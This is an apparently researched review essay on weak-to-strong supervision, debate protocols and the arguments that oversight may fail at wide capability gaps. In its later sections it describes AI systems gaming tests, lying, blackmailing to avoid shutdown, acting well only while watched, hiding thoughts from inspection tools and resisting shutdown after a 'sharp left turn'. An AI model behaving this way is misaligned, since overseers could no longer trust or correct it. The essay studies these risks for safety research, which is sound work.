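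Whether a wider gap helps therefore depends on what makes the student stronger. Charikar and colleagues found that with little data, a less expressive model could learn the better representation, and they argue that this model should then count as the strong one. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger language models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, which suggests that better representations outweighed extra flexibility in those models, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this to continue at wider gaps.

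In tests on synthetic data and three sets of molecular measurements, the gain nearly equaled the misfit. The synthetic tests trained only a linear layer on a fixed representation, so they satisfied the convexity assumption by design, but language models usually don't satisfy it. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to other losses, including the cross-entropy used in classification. It also relaxed the convexity assumption by considering weighted averages of *k* strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as *k* grows. This brings the theory closer to practice, although developers normally train one student rather than averaging many.

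### Wrong labels and missing labels

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) studied supervisors that mislabel some examples and leave others unlabeled. In their main example, the supervisor labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and leaves other reviews unlabeled. A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by looking for the same two words. It then repeats every error and has no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word. A student with a good representation of sentences may do better, because it tends to treat reviews with similar meanings alike.

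These theorems depend on two conditions, expansion and robustness. Expansion requires that groups of correctly labeled examples in the data have enough close neighbors, such as paraphrases, among the wrongly labeled ones. Robustness requires that the student usually give an example and its neighbors the same label. If both hold, a student that copies a wrong label will also mislabel some correctly labeled neighbors, and training penalizes those errors.

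For one class of examples, such as the positive reviews, let α be the supervisor's error rate, *e* the rate at which the student disagrees with the labels, *u* the share of examples on which the student isn't robust, and *c* the strength of the expansion. If α is below one half and *e* and *u* are small enough, the student's true error rate is at most

*e* + α(1 − 3*c*/2) + 2α*u*/(1 − 2α).

If a supervisor errs 20% of the time and a perfectly robust student disagrees with 15% of its labels, then with *c* at 0.8 the student's error is at most 11%, so it must have corrected some of the labels. With *c* at 0.4, the limit is 23%, and the student may be worse than its supervisor. By the same theorem, a student that reproduced every label with *c* at 0.8 would have to give different answers to an example and some neighbor in more than 32% of cases.

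The theory guarantees good performance on unlabeled examples only when those examples have enough neighbors among both the correctly and the wrongly labeled ones. These neighbors connect the student's behavior where it has labels to its behavior where it has none. The student must also fit the labels well and be robust on the unlabeled examples.

Lang and colleagues estimated the expansion for the two-word rule on film reviews, using language models to write the paraphrases. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence representation. The table gives the student's worst result over five training runs.

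| Reviews | Supervisor's error | Calculated limit on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labeled | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive, labeled | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| Negative, unlabeled | No labels | 37% | 16% |
| Positive, unlabeled | No labels | 33% | 29% |

The calculation correctly separated the negative reviews, where the student fixed most of the supervisor's errors, from the positive ones, where it fixed none on balance. Expansion was 0.85 for the labeled negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones. This result is encouraging but comes from only one simple task.

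These bounds also don't include the size of the gap. A more capable student does better if it is more consistent across paraphrases, and worse if it uses its extra capacity to memorize the labels. The bounds do include the supervisor's error rate, which must stay below one half in each class. The theorem no longer applies if the gap widens because the questions have become so hard that the supervisor judges most wrong answers to be right.

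### When more labels or a more flexible student remove the gain

Other researchers have studied how the gain changes with the amount of data, using models simple enough to solve. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified neural network whose internal features are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the weights on those features, with a penalty on large weights. The supervisor learns from *n* noisy examples of the truth, and the student learns only from the supervisor's answers on new inputs. Both errors follow scaling laws, falling as powers of *n*, and the researchers studied whether the student's error can fall faster than the supervisor's.

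The student's error can't shrink at a faster rate than the supervisor's if the supervisor is tuned as well as possible, because the best achievable exponent is the same for both. But if the supervisor has fitted too much of the noise in its data, a suitably restrained student with enough labels can always achieve a faster rate. In one case the formulas allow, the supervisor's error falls as *n*^(−0.2) and the student's as *n*^(−2/3), so 1,000 times as much data reduces the supervisor's error about fourfold and the student's a hundredfold. The student can reach the best possible rate even when the supervisor's error doesn't shrink at all.

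The formulas describe an approximation to the true error. This approximation closely matched simulations and a test on images of handwritten digits. The proof that it is accurate covers only some of the cases, but Wu and colleagues conjecture that it holds more widely.

The student's scaling law improves on the supervisor's only if the supervisor is "richer", meaning that it effectively fits finer detail than the student. This nearly reverses the usual meaning of weak and strong. The supervisor is weak because it fits noise, and the student is strong because it is restrained enough to filter the noise out. Widening the gap by giving the student more freedom would therefore remove the improvement. The model also leaves out the knowledge a student already has from pretraining, which is the most important source of improvement for language models.

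*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows, in an even simpler setting, how adding labels can erase the student's gain over its supervisor. Both are the same kind of linear model with *p* weights, trained by the same rule until they fit their data exactly. The student is trained on the supervisor's labels for *m* new inputs. If *m* is less than *p*, many settings of the weights fit those labels, and the student takes the one with the smallest weights. It therefore picks up only part of the supervisor's signal and part of its noise. With too few labels, it misses too much of the signal. Once *m* reaches *p*, the labels determine every weight, so the student becomes an exact copy of the supervisor and the gain is zero.

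The outcome in between depends on the noise and on how the data vary. The student may outperform its supervisor at every *m* below *p*, in one limited range, or in two separate ranges. In the last case, the gain would disappear and then return as more labels were added, and a curve fitted to the first range would predict neither change.

The paper then gives the student more features than the supervisor, so the result depends explicitly on the gap in size. Under some conditions, the student improves on its supervisor only if the number of labels stays within limits. Under others, it improves only if its number of features exceeds a threshold, and more labels then help. Whichever is scarcer, labels or features, determines how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out. A larger student can therefore improve on its supervisor where a smaller one could not, but once labels are scarcer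 than features, adding features only reduces estimation noise.

None of this theory gives a curve of PGR against the capability gap. To derive one, researchers would need to know how misfit, robustness or effective flexibility changes from one generation of models to the next, which is also an empirical trend they would have to extrapolate.

### Debate as an interactive proof

Theoretical work on debate aims to make extrapolation unnecessary. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced AI debate in 2018 and analyzed it with tools from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a checker with little computing power questions far more powerful provers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) states that the 2018 work proved a limited judge can correctly decide problems much more complex than it could solve alone.

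The method divides the problem repeatedly. Suppose one debater claims to know the result of a computation with a million steps. It splits the claim into two, one for each half of the computation. Its opponent says which half contains an error, and the first debater splits that half again. After 20 rounds a single step is left, and the judge checks it. A computation twice as long needs only one more round, and the final check is no harder. If every question could be divided like this, and the debaters always found the errors, a huge increase in the capability gap would require only a few more rounds.

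The same thing can happen in ordinary work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine one model that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value, and the first model defends the function by tracing through the code. Eventually they disagree only about which version of a software library is installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

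The 2018 proof assumed that both debaters have unlimited computing power. This assumption matters because the honest debater has to find the error wherever its opponent has put it, and a real model may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where.

### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes described this difficulty in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. In her example, the debaters argue over whether a very large number is prime. The number is the product of two large secret primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. The security of a widely used form of encryption depends on such numbers being hard to factor.

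The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one range contains a factor, but not which one. If it picks a range at random, it will probably pick one without a factor and lose. If it picks one with a factor, the opponent divides that range into ten smaller ones. A judge watching the debate would see the honest debater repeatedly fail to find a flaw, as they would if the number were prime.

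Making both debaters more capable doesn't necessarily help, since the dishonest one can hide the flaw in a harder problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments appeared in Barnes's earlier experiments without anyone designing them. They suspect that debates may tend toward such arguments in some settings.

In an earlier paper from 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem with a protocol called doubly-efficient debate. It guarantees that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation. However, the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form people can judge, even though the judge needs to read only a little of it. For a program, this would mean documenting how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. The protocol also covers fewer problems than the original.

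### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

The 2025 protocol keeps the repeated division but doesn't require the honest side to locate the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debaters repeat these steps on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person judges. The prover earns a reward only if the estimator was wrong in the direction the prover named, and a larger error earns a larger reward.

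Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, and can then show only that the estimate was 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so the prover gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

But a dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against an honest prover. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one. The estimator can insist that exactly one is false, without saying which. It is then only 10 percentage points off on each subclaim but completely wrong about the conclusion. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability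 at most ρε, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is.

In the example with ten subclaims, ρ is 10. An argument that rests on many independent pieces of evidence can have a much lower ρ. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

The main theorem has two parts:

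- An honest prover can win against any estimator, provided it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable.
- For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that wins on average without using vastly more computation, even if the argument is unstable.

A correct but unstable argument therefore loses, which the researchers consider an error on the side of safety. This excludes many mathematical proofs, in which a single false step ruins the conclusion. They suggest having a computer check those proofs instead.

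The capability gap appears in this theorem as the depth of the argument, *d*, the number of times the debaters must divide the claim before a person can judge a piece of it. The reward that separates honest from dishonest provers shrinks as 1/ρ^*d*, so training needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates to get a useful signal. With ten subclaims at each of six levels, the full argument has a million pieces. If ρ is 4, the signal appears after roughly 4,000 debates, instead of the million that simple recursion would need. At 12 levels, it takes about 17 million debates, although the judge's task is just as easy. Better arguments can slow this growth by lowering ρ, the factor by which each added level multiplies the number of debates.

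The limit on the estimator's effort also has a large hidden constant, which contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. A real estimator may need far less effort, because the proof gives only an upper limit, but the theorem doesn't show that the effort would be practical.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in this theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three of its authors found the error and corrected it in a revised version dated July 2026. Even a guarantee based on a proof therefore needs some time and outside checking before anyone relies on it for a dangerous system.

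The theorem models the human judge as an oracle, whose answers are correct by definition. People only have to judge narrow questions, which should make them more reliable, but the proof doesn't cover systematic human mistakes on those questions. The researchers list such mistakes as an open problem, along with debaters that hide information in their subclaims. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The theorem doesn't cover claims that no one can break down into pieces people can judge, which are the most worrying form of a qualitative gap.

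### Checking the assumptions in real models

Misfit has a practical advantage over PGR: developers can measure it without ground truth, by comparing the student's answers with the supervisor's. But a large misfit indicates improvement only if the student can represent the truth, or come close. A student that answers "yes" to every question may also disagree with its supervisor often. Distinguishing this from real improvement requires ground truth, or some other reason to believe that the student is capable of the task.

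Expansion is harder to measure. The method used by Lang and colleagues needs a sample of correctly labeled examples. Finding the group of examples with the weakest expansion is also computationally intractable in general, so they searched for it with a randomized heuristic that could miss the worst case. Researchers could repeat the measurement on harder tasks with known answers to see whether the bound still predicts where students correct their supervisors.

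The regression results depend on quantities such as the noise in the supervisor's training data and the number of directions in which the data vary. These quantities are well defined in a linear model, but their equivalents in language model fine-tuning aren't clear. It is easier to test the qualitative prediction that gains can rise and then fall as the number of labels grows. *Distillation Scaling Laws* found such a fall in language models trained mainly on their teachers' outputs.

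For debate, the theory gives developers a way to monitor training without an answer key. If an honest and stable argument is available and training works, the prover's average reward should exceed a known threshold, while the average reward of a prover that often lies should fall below it. This depends on having a good estimator. The proof shows that one exists by describing how to construct it, but nobody can carry out the construction because each step requires access to the truth. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces a good enough estimator. If it doesn't, a dishonest prover could earn a high reward, and the developers might mistake this for success.

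Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work. The example with the secret primes suggests one way to start. Researchers can multiply two large primes and keep the factors secret, so they know exactly where the flaw in a debater's argument lies even if no existing model could find it. Oversight research rarely has such ground truth for problems that are too hard for both debaters. Researchers could then measure whether a trained estimator assigns sensible probabilities, whether arguments can move it away from them, and whether this changes as the prover becomes more capable. Stability would be much harder to test on questions such as whether a large program is safe to run, where nobody has planted the flaw and the debaters' own subclaims may be the only description of the argument.

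## Arguments that the trend will break, and the replies

People who expect oversight to break down have proposed several causes that would take effect only at capability gaps wider than any researchers have measured. Nobody can observe such a breakdown yet, but experiments at moderate gaps can test some of the premises behind these proposals.

### Saying what the supervisor would say

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the example of an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery to explain how a student might learn to tell its supervisor only what the supervisor already believes. The system's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast footage looks good to people. Some of these sequences stop a thief, but others swap the diamond for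 a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, because otherwise it couldn't forecast the footage accurately. The researchers therefore consider training another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can reliably answer questions only about scenarios they understand, such as those in which a weak AI system operates the vault and tampers with the camera clumsily. At least two kinds of reporter would get all of these questions right. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer. Training can't distinguish between them because their answers differ only when the tampering is too sophisticated for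 people to notice. In those cases, the translator reports the tampering, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Whether a translator or a simulator is easier to learn may depend on the capability gap. A person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault or in a robber's bag, whereas the predictor might only track what occupies each point in space. Translation probably gets harder as the predictor's representation of the world moves further from ours, but simulating a person doesn't necessarily get harder. Training might therefore produce translators at small gaps and simulators at large ones, though either would score excellently at small gaps.

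Labeling errors also favor the simulator, because it reproduces the supervisor's mistakes and so fits the labels better than an honest reporter would. Christiano and colleagues still can't rule out the simulator, even though they mostly assume perfect labels.

Burns and colleagues describe a related weakness in their own experiments, which they call imitation saliency. Future models will probably predict human labels more easily than the students in these experiments predicted a small model's labels. To test what happens when imitation is easy, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to every question, followed by "What do you think?" Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, which rewards a student for trusting its own predictions, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. This is an extreme case, since the student could read the supervisor's answer. But it shows that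 the confidence loss, the method that worked best at wide gaps, offers little protection once imitation becomes trivial.

Another test compared two kinds of supervisor error. In one version, the supervisors used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce their judgments exactly, and it barely improved on them. In the other, the researchers randomly flipped correct labels until the error rate was the same. The student couldn't predict those errors, and it became much more accurate than its labels. PGR measured with one kind of supervisor may therefore poorly predict PGR with another, even if both are equally accurate. Human errors tend to follow patterns, so they are probably closer to the first version.

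Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because the predictor already has to understand the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. But they study worst cases, so they reject a training method if they find one coherent counterexample. The human simulator is such a counterexample. It shows that good scores at small gaps don't guarantee honesty at larger ones, but it doesn't establish how likely the failure is.

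Training directly against simulation is difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or depend heavily on the predictor's internal state. A simulator could earn that reward by using the internal state as a random seed to choose among the situations a person would consider possible, which would make its answers more varied but no more honest.

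Researchers can still study imitation well at moderate gaps. They could train students of increasing size on labels from non-experts and use experts' answers to count how often each student repeats the non-experts' mistakes. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of a small model's mistakes. If larger students instead copied more mistakes from human supervisors, the break would already have begun at gaps where people can detect it. If larger students kept copying fewer human mistakes over several generations of models, imitation would become a less likely cause of failure, at least for mistakes that experts can identify.

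### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Burns and colleagues also raise the concern of pretraining leakage in their own results, since the students' pretraining data probably included text much like the test questions. A superhuman model might instead learn things its training text never states, through reinforcement learning or from patterns in raw data. If such knowledge is harder to elicit, PGR should drop once tasks go beyond what people have written about, even if it rose on every benchmark before that.

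The researchers' partial reply is the image experiment in which two students outperformed their supervisor, AlexNet. The students, two DINO models, were pretrained without category labels. The researchers kept both models fixed and trained only a linear classifier on each one's internal features, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images. Weak supervision can therefore draw out knowledge that a student has never seen in the form of answers, even from a model that nobody can prompt with a question.

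The experiment addresses only half of the concern. The students' knowledge was latent, but people had defined the categories and could recognize them. The stronger student's ceiling of 74.9% came from a linear classifier trained on correct labels, so the student's features already largely matched human categories. Knowledge that doesn't match any human category might be much less accessible. PGR was also lower for the stronger student, as a pessimist would expect, but two students are too few to establish a trend.

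Another way to look for latent knowledge is to compare what a model can recognize with what it reports. Jan Leike's December 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* describes such a comparison by his team at OpenAI. The team measured how well a model could tell flawed answers from sound ones and how well it could point out the flaws when asked. A large difference would mean that the model could detect flaws it wasn't reporting. The difference was surprisingly small, and the team struggled to produce a clear example of the problem in toy tasks or on a set of programs built for the purpose. However, the difference didn't shrink in larger models, which Leike found worrying. Researchers can repeat this comparison at any capability gap where someone can still confirm the flaws.

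Burns and colleagues also suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt works best when the model has seen similar text before. Prompting their largest students with a few weakly labeled examples worked about as well as, or better than, ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. If leakage is the reason, that advantage should shrink on tasks missing from the pretraining text.

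Games allow a more direct test. A program can learn chess by playing against itself, without human examples, and a stronger program can grade its moves. Researchers could compare PGR on a skill learned this way with PGR on an equally difficult skill that a model learned from human text. A lower PGR for the self-taught skill would support the premise and give a rough idea of how much to discount the existing results.

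### Errors that look like good work

Supervision can also fail when the student neither imitates its supervisor nor hides anything. Training rewards work that looks good to the supervisor, and at small capability gaps most of that work is good. As the student takes on harder tasks, more of its mistakes will be ones the supervisor can't recognize. Beyond some gap, the supervisor's approval may carry little information about quality, even if the supervisor has help.

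The supervisor's own records might not show this happening. Suppose 10% of the programs a model writes contain a serious flaw, and reviewers catch 80% of the flawed ones. Out of every hundred programs, they catch eight flawed ones and miss two. A later model writes flawed programs only 2% of the time, but the flaws are subtler and reviewers catch just 10% of them. They now catch 0.2 flawed programs per hundred and miss 1.8. Reviewers who count only what they catch would see a 40-fold drop in flawed programs, although the number they miss has fallen by only a tenth.

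Leike's main reply in 2022 was that work is generally easier to evaluate than to produce. Checking a solution to a mathematical puzzle often takes far less effort than finding one, and sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play. He also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of acceptance decisions.

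This figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show accuracy, since two committees can overlook the same flaw. The better evidence is that committees agreed 94% of the time on accepting the most highly rated papers, which suggests that reviewers can at least recognize work that stands out.

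Leike himself gives several exceptions to the claim that evaluation is easier than generation. Checking a signature is harder than writing one's own. An adversary can also make evaluation much harder, for example by planting a backdoor in a model through the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know about this technique would miss it in the code. And if reviewers can't safely run a program, finding a hidden flaw might take more work than rewriting the program from scratch.

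With help from AI systems, people can check more than they could alone. In one experiment Leike describes, people found 50% more flaws with a model's critiques than without them. But the task wasn't hard for people, and the model wasn't superhuman. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar remedy for the vault, with more cameras and more attentive reviewers. They think it is sensible but may stop working against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also dislike having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

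Leike, by then at Anthropic, returned to the problem in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He wrote that current methods rely on people reading and understanding what models produce, so they won't work the same way once people can't. His team had spent much of 2025 on oversight for hard tasks without clear criteria and had made little progress. Their best guess was that their labeled tasks didn't benefit much from reasoning, so methods based on reasoning couldn't help. If so, the lack of progress was partly due to the choice of tasks and is weaker evidence about the capability gap.

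Some kinds of work may stay checkable for longer than others. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* makes this point about alignment research, where people disagree about what counts as progress. A commenter on Leike's 2026 essay adds that even routine programming involves many small judgment calls, such as which patterns in the data to report, so reviewers can't separate the uncheckable part and examine it on its own. If copies of the same model do all the work, they may also make the same misjudgments, with no independent group to notice.

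Researchers can measure this at moderate gaps by planting flaws. Leike describes experiments in which researchers deliberately make an answer better or worse, keep the reviewers and the model the same, and vary the help that reviewers get. Successively stronger models could plant the flaws, as in Engels and colleagues' code game. This can work even when no reviewer could have found the flaw, if somebody can confirm it afterward. For example, a backdoor may be almost impossible to spot in the code but obvious once someone enters the trigger. The method doesn't cover a model's unintentional mistakes, because nobody has a record of where they are.

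### Good behavior while it would be caught

A student with goals of its own might behave well only where its supervisor could catch it misbehaving. When the capability gap is small, the supervisor could catch it nearly everywhere, so it would act as an honest student does, but it would stop doing so once the gap was large enough.

Mikhail Samin argues in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* that training wouldn't remove goals unrelated to human interests. A system with such a goal would earn a high score if it understood that it needed one to achieve the goal. Training would then improve its ability to score well without changing the goal.

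Bayes' theorem shows how little good behavior reveals in this case. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a student is strategic and an 80% chance that it is honest. Let *s* be the probability that a strategic student passes one check, and *h* the probability that an honest one does. If the checks are independent, then after *n* passes in a row the probability that the student is strategic is

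0.2*s*ⁿ / (0.2*s*ⁿ + 0.8*h*ⁿ).

If *s* and *h* are equal, they cancel, and the answer is 0.2 however many checks the student passes. A hundred successes, or a million, leave the observer exactly where they started. The result depends heavily on small differences between *s* and *h*:

| Strategic student passes | Honest student passes | Probability of strategic after 100 passes | After 1,000 passes |
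|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 20% | 20% |
| 99.99% | 100% | 19.8% | 18.4% |
| 99% | 100% | 8.4% | About 0.001% |
| 99% | 98% | 41% | 99.98% |

A long series of successes nearly rules out a strategic student that slips up once in a hundred checks (third row), but a thousand successes are only slight evidence against one that slips up once in 10,000 (second row). Strategic students would presumably slip up less often as they became more capable, so the same number of successes would be weaker evidence at larger capability gaps.

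In the last row, success makes the observer more suspicious, which can happen when the supervisor makes mistakes. An honest student fails a check whenever it gives a right answer that the supervisor believes is wrong, whereas a strategic student can pass every check by saying what the supervisor wants to hear.

If strategic and honest students are equally likely to pass a check, they are also equally likely to fail it, so a failure wouldn't raise the probability that a student is strategic above 20%. Someone who dismisses every success on these grounds can't also count ordinary failures as support. They would need a failure that is more likely from a strategic student than from an honest one, such as an attempt to switch off monitoring.

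The starting figure of 20% also needs justification, and people disagree about it. Burns and colleagues assume in their plan that newly pretrained models won't have long-term goals and so won't be deceptive, though they stress that this needs checking. If they are right, the risk comes mainly from later training, and developers could look for when strategic behavior begins.

More tests of the same kind at moderate gaps won't settle the matter, but tests that a strategic student is less likely to pass could. For example, experts could check the work when the student expects only non-experts to check it. This works only if the student doesn't anticipate the expert check, as Yudkowsky noted about sandwiching, and models may recognize that they are being tested.

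Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations, since two students that behave identically might still differ internally. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) uses classifiers called probes to look for activation patterns that indicate the truth even when the model's answer is false. Researchers can test such probes at moderate gaps on models they have trained to mislead. Success would be evidence about *s*, although a model that learned to deceive on its own might represent the truth differently.

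Yudkowsky expects that looking inside models would delay the break in the trend but not prevent it. In his 2021 comments on Cotra's proposal, he argued that tools for inspecting a model would still detect a system capable of fooling people through its behavior, but a more capable system might learn to hide its thoughts from the tools as well. Evan Hubinger, then his colleague, agreed that once a model is actively trying to trick such tools, it is too late. He was more hopeful about using them earlier, because a training process can produce bad results by accident but doesn't plan against its overseers. They therefore have a better chance of noticing deceptive tendencies as these form than of detecting them in a model that is already deceptive.

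### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, another colleague of Yudkowsky's, predicts a much broader break. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he argues that some AI system's abilities will eventually begin to generalize far beyond its training, but he predicts that the qualities that made it safe will not generalize with them. He expects the system to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats, much as humans reached the Moon without evolving for rocket engineering. He calls this change the "sharp left turn".

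Soares argues that abilities generalize further than good intentions because there is broadly one way to think accurately, and many different tasks teach it, while nothing comparable pulls a system toward the goals its developers intended. Steven Byrnes reviews the debate in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and quotes Yudkowsky's version, in which reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs. Failed predictions correct a system's wrong beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a goal that happens to match the intended one throughout training, even if the two differ greatly elsewhere.

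Human evolution is the main example. Natural selection favored hunger and sexual desire because they led our ancestors to leave more descendants. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they kept these desires but didn't adopt reproduction as their goal, and they invented contraception.

Soares imagines a developer whose systems follow instructions in many simulated environments, let operators remove them from games, and answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. He expects results like these before the turn and doesn't find them reassuring. Afterward, the system would understand that being shut down interferes with whatever it is trying to achieve, and it would no longer accept shutdown as it was trained to. On this view, oversight scores should keep improving until shortly before they stop predicting how the system will behave.

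One reply is that human evolution is a poor guide to AI progress. According to Byrnes, Quintin Pope argues that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass on ideas much faster. Language models already absorb human ideas very quickly, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump in capability from them.

Byrnes also finds the evolution analogy weak, but he considers Pope's account incomplete. People produce and share ideas, but they also pick out the good ones and build on them, which can take them arbitrarily far beyond what they started with. When he wrote, OpenAI's o1 was among the newest models, and he thought public models did this only to a very limited extent. What they worked out in a conversation didn't permanently change what they knew. An AI system that could do all of this without people might improve suddenly after all.

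The other disagreement is about motivation. As Byrnes summarizes it, optimists say that a robust motivation to obey would guide an AI system in many kinds of new situations, while pessimists ask whether the system has that motivation at all. The two sides could agree that such a motivation would generalize and still disagree about whether training has produced it, which raises again the problem of telling an honest student from one that only behaves honestly.

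Soares admits that his theory is inconvenient to test, because people have already seen most of the warning signs he expects before a sharp left turn. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might systems that pass certain capability levels without such a turn, but he can't specify those levels in advance. Without specified levels, successes at moderate gaps wouldn't count against his prediction until very late.

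Soares's premise that capabilities generalize further than alignment is easier to test than his prediction. Researchers could train a model to be accurate and honest about its uncertainty in one field, then measure both in increasingly unfamiliar fields. If honesty declined much faster than accuracy, the premise would hold on a small scale. If they declined together, Soares could still say that the relevant kind of generalization hadn't begun, but he would have less support for the claim that the difference is a general feature of training.

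### The case for continuity

More hopeful researchers generally don't claim that people can supervise a vastly superhuman system directly. In 2022, Leike's goal was to build a system good enough at alignment research to speed up progress and later help with more capable systems. In 2026, he described the target as a system as good as people at this research and more trustworthy. People should be able to understand the system's work because it is in their own field. The oversight results would then only have to hold at capability gaps slightly larger than those tested.

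Burns and colleagues make a similar assumption when they suggest that supervisors may only need to bridge a gap of about four orders of magnitude in effective compute, well within the range of pretraining compute across their own models. But a human supervisor can't be measured in effective compute.

The plan also works only if capabilities grow gradually. Burns and colleagues assume that moderately superhuman models will exist long enough to help solve the rest of the problem. Leike wrote in January 2026 that the path to an automated researcher "looks pretty continuous". Claude, Anthropic's model, was already writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts, and he expected the remaining progress to come in small improvements, so developers could adjust their safeguards with each one. He also warned that automating AI research might speed up progress so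 much that little time would be left.

The models of early 2025 fit Cotra's expectation that failures will appear in milder forms first. Leike says Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of the models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. These failures made him nervous enough to write an internal memo. By November, Anthropic's models did much better in automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behavior and another judges the result. Relatively simple changes to the training data had reduced one type of misbehavior to nearly zero.

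The last argument is that drawing out what a model already knows is easier than teaching it. Leike points to InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained on human feedback. About 50,000 human comparisons improved people's ratings of its answers as much as making the model more than 100 times larger did. If so little feedback can have that effect, weak supervision may be able to draw out much of what a model knows. But people could judge the tasks in this case, so the result doesn't show whether feedback can draw out knowledge that people lack.

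Samin objects that all of this evidence comes from systems below the superhuman threshold. He expected weaker-than-human systems to be able to oversee one another, so he learns little about superhuman ones from seeing it happen. He also doubts that a safe automated researcher can exist. He argues that any system able to do enough difficult thinking to solve alignment in a short time would already count as superhuman, even if it consisted of many human-level copies working together. Building it safely would therefore require solving alignment first.

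A reader replied that a hard problem can have easier parts, just as a lemma can be easier to prove than the theorem that depends on it. For example, a program that only proves theorems might settle important mathematical questions about alignment without being dangerous. Samin answered that specialized tools could help with such parts but not with the hardest thinking. Better oversight scores wouldn't resolve this disagreement about how alignment research divides up. A record of which research problems AI systems solve, and how much human direction they need, would be more relevant.

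Gradual growth in capability also doesn't guarantee gradual change in behavior. Suppose a strategic student would lose nine times as much from being caught as it would gain from misbehaving undetected. Misbehaving then pays off only when its chance of being caught is below 10%. If that chance falls from 50% to 30%, 20%, 12% and then 8% over five generations, only the fifth misbehaves. Real students would probably sometimes misjudge their chances, so with enough tests some of the earlier generations should misbehave and be caught. This gives some reason to expect warnings, but less than the smooth growth in capability might suggest.

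Cotra's expectation depends on timing in a similar way. Failures are visible only while models can misbehave deliberately but cannot yet hide it. If that period covers half the improvement between one tested model and the next, there is a 50% chance that no tested model will fall within it. Testing models more often during training would lower that chance, as would slower progress.

Hubinger is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky or Samin. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he considers most current language models pretty well aligned but expects the hard part to come later. Leike agrees that overseeing systems people can't understand is unsolved, and calls the present situation "easy mode". The disagreement is mainly about how much success on easy mode should count. Leike argued in 2022 that it must count for something, because difficulty aligning current systems would have been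 a reason to worry more about later ones. His argument holds as long as failure was a real possibility under his opponents' theories as well as his own. Samin says he predicted the success, so it changes his view very little.

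## How well trends in machine learning have been projected before

Nobody has yet projected an oversight trend to a superhuman gap and checked the result. But researchers have projected many other trends in machine learning and have checked some of those projections. The results are only indirect evidence about oversight, since these trends don't involve a supervisor, but they do show which kinds of measurement tend to keep following a fitted curve.

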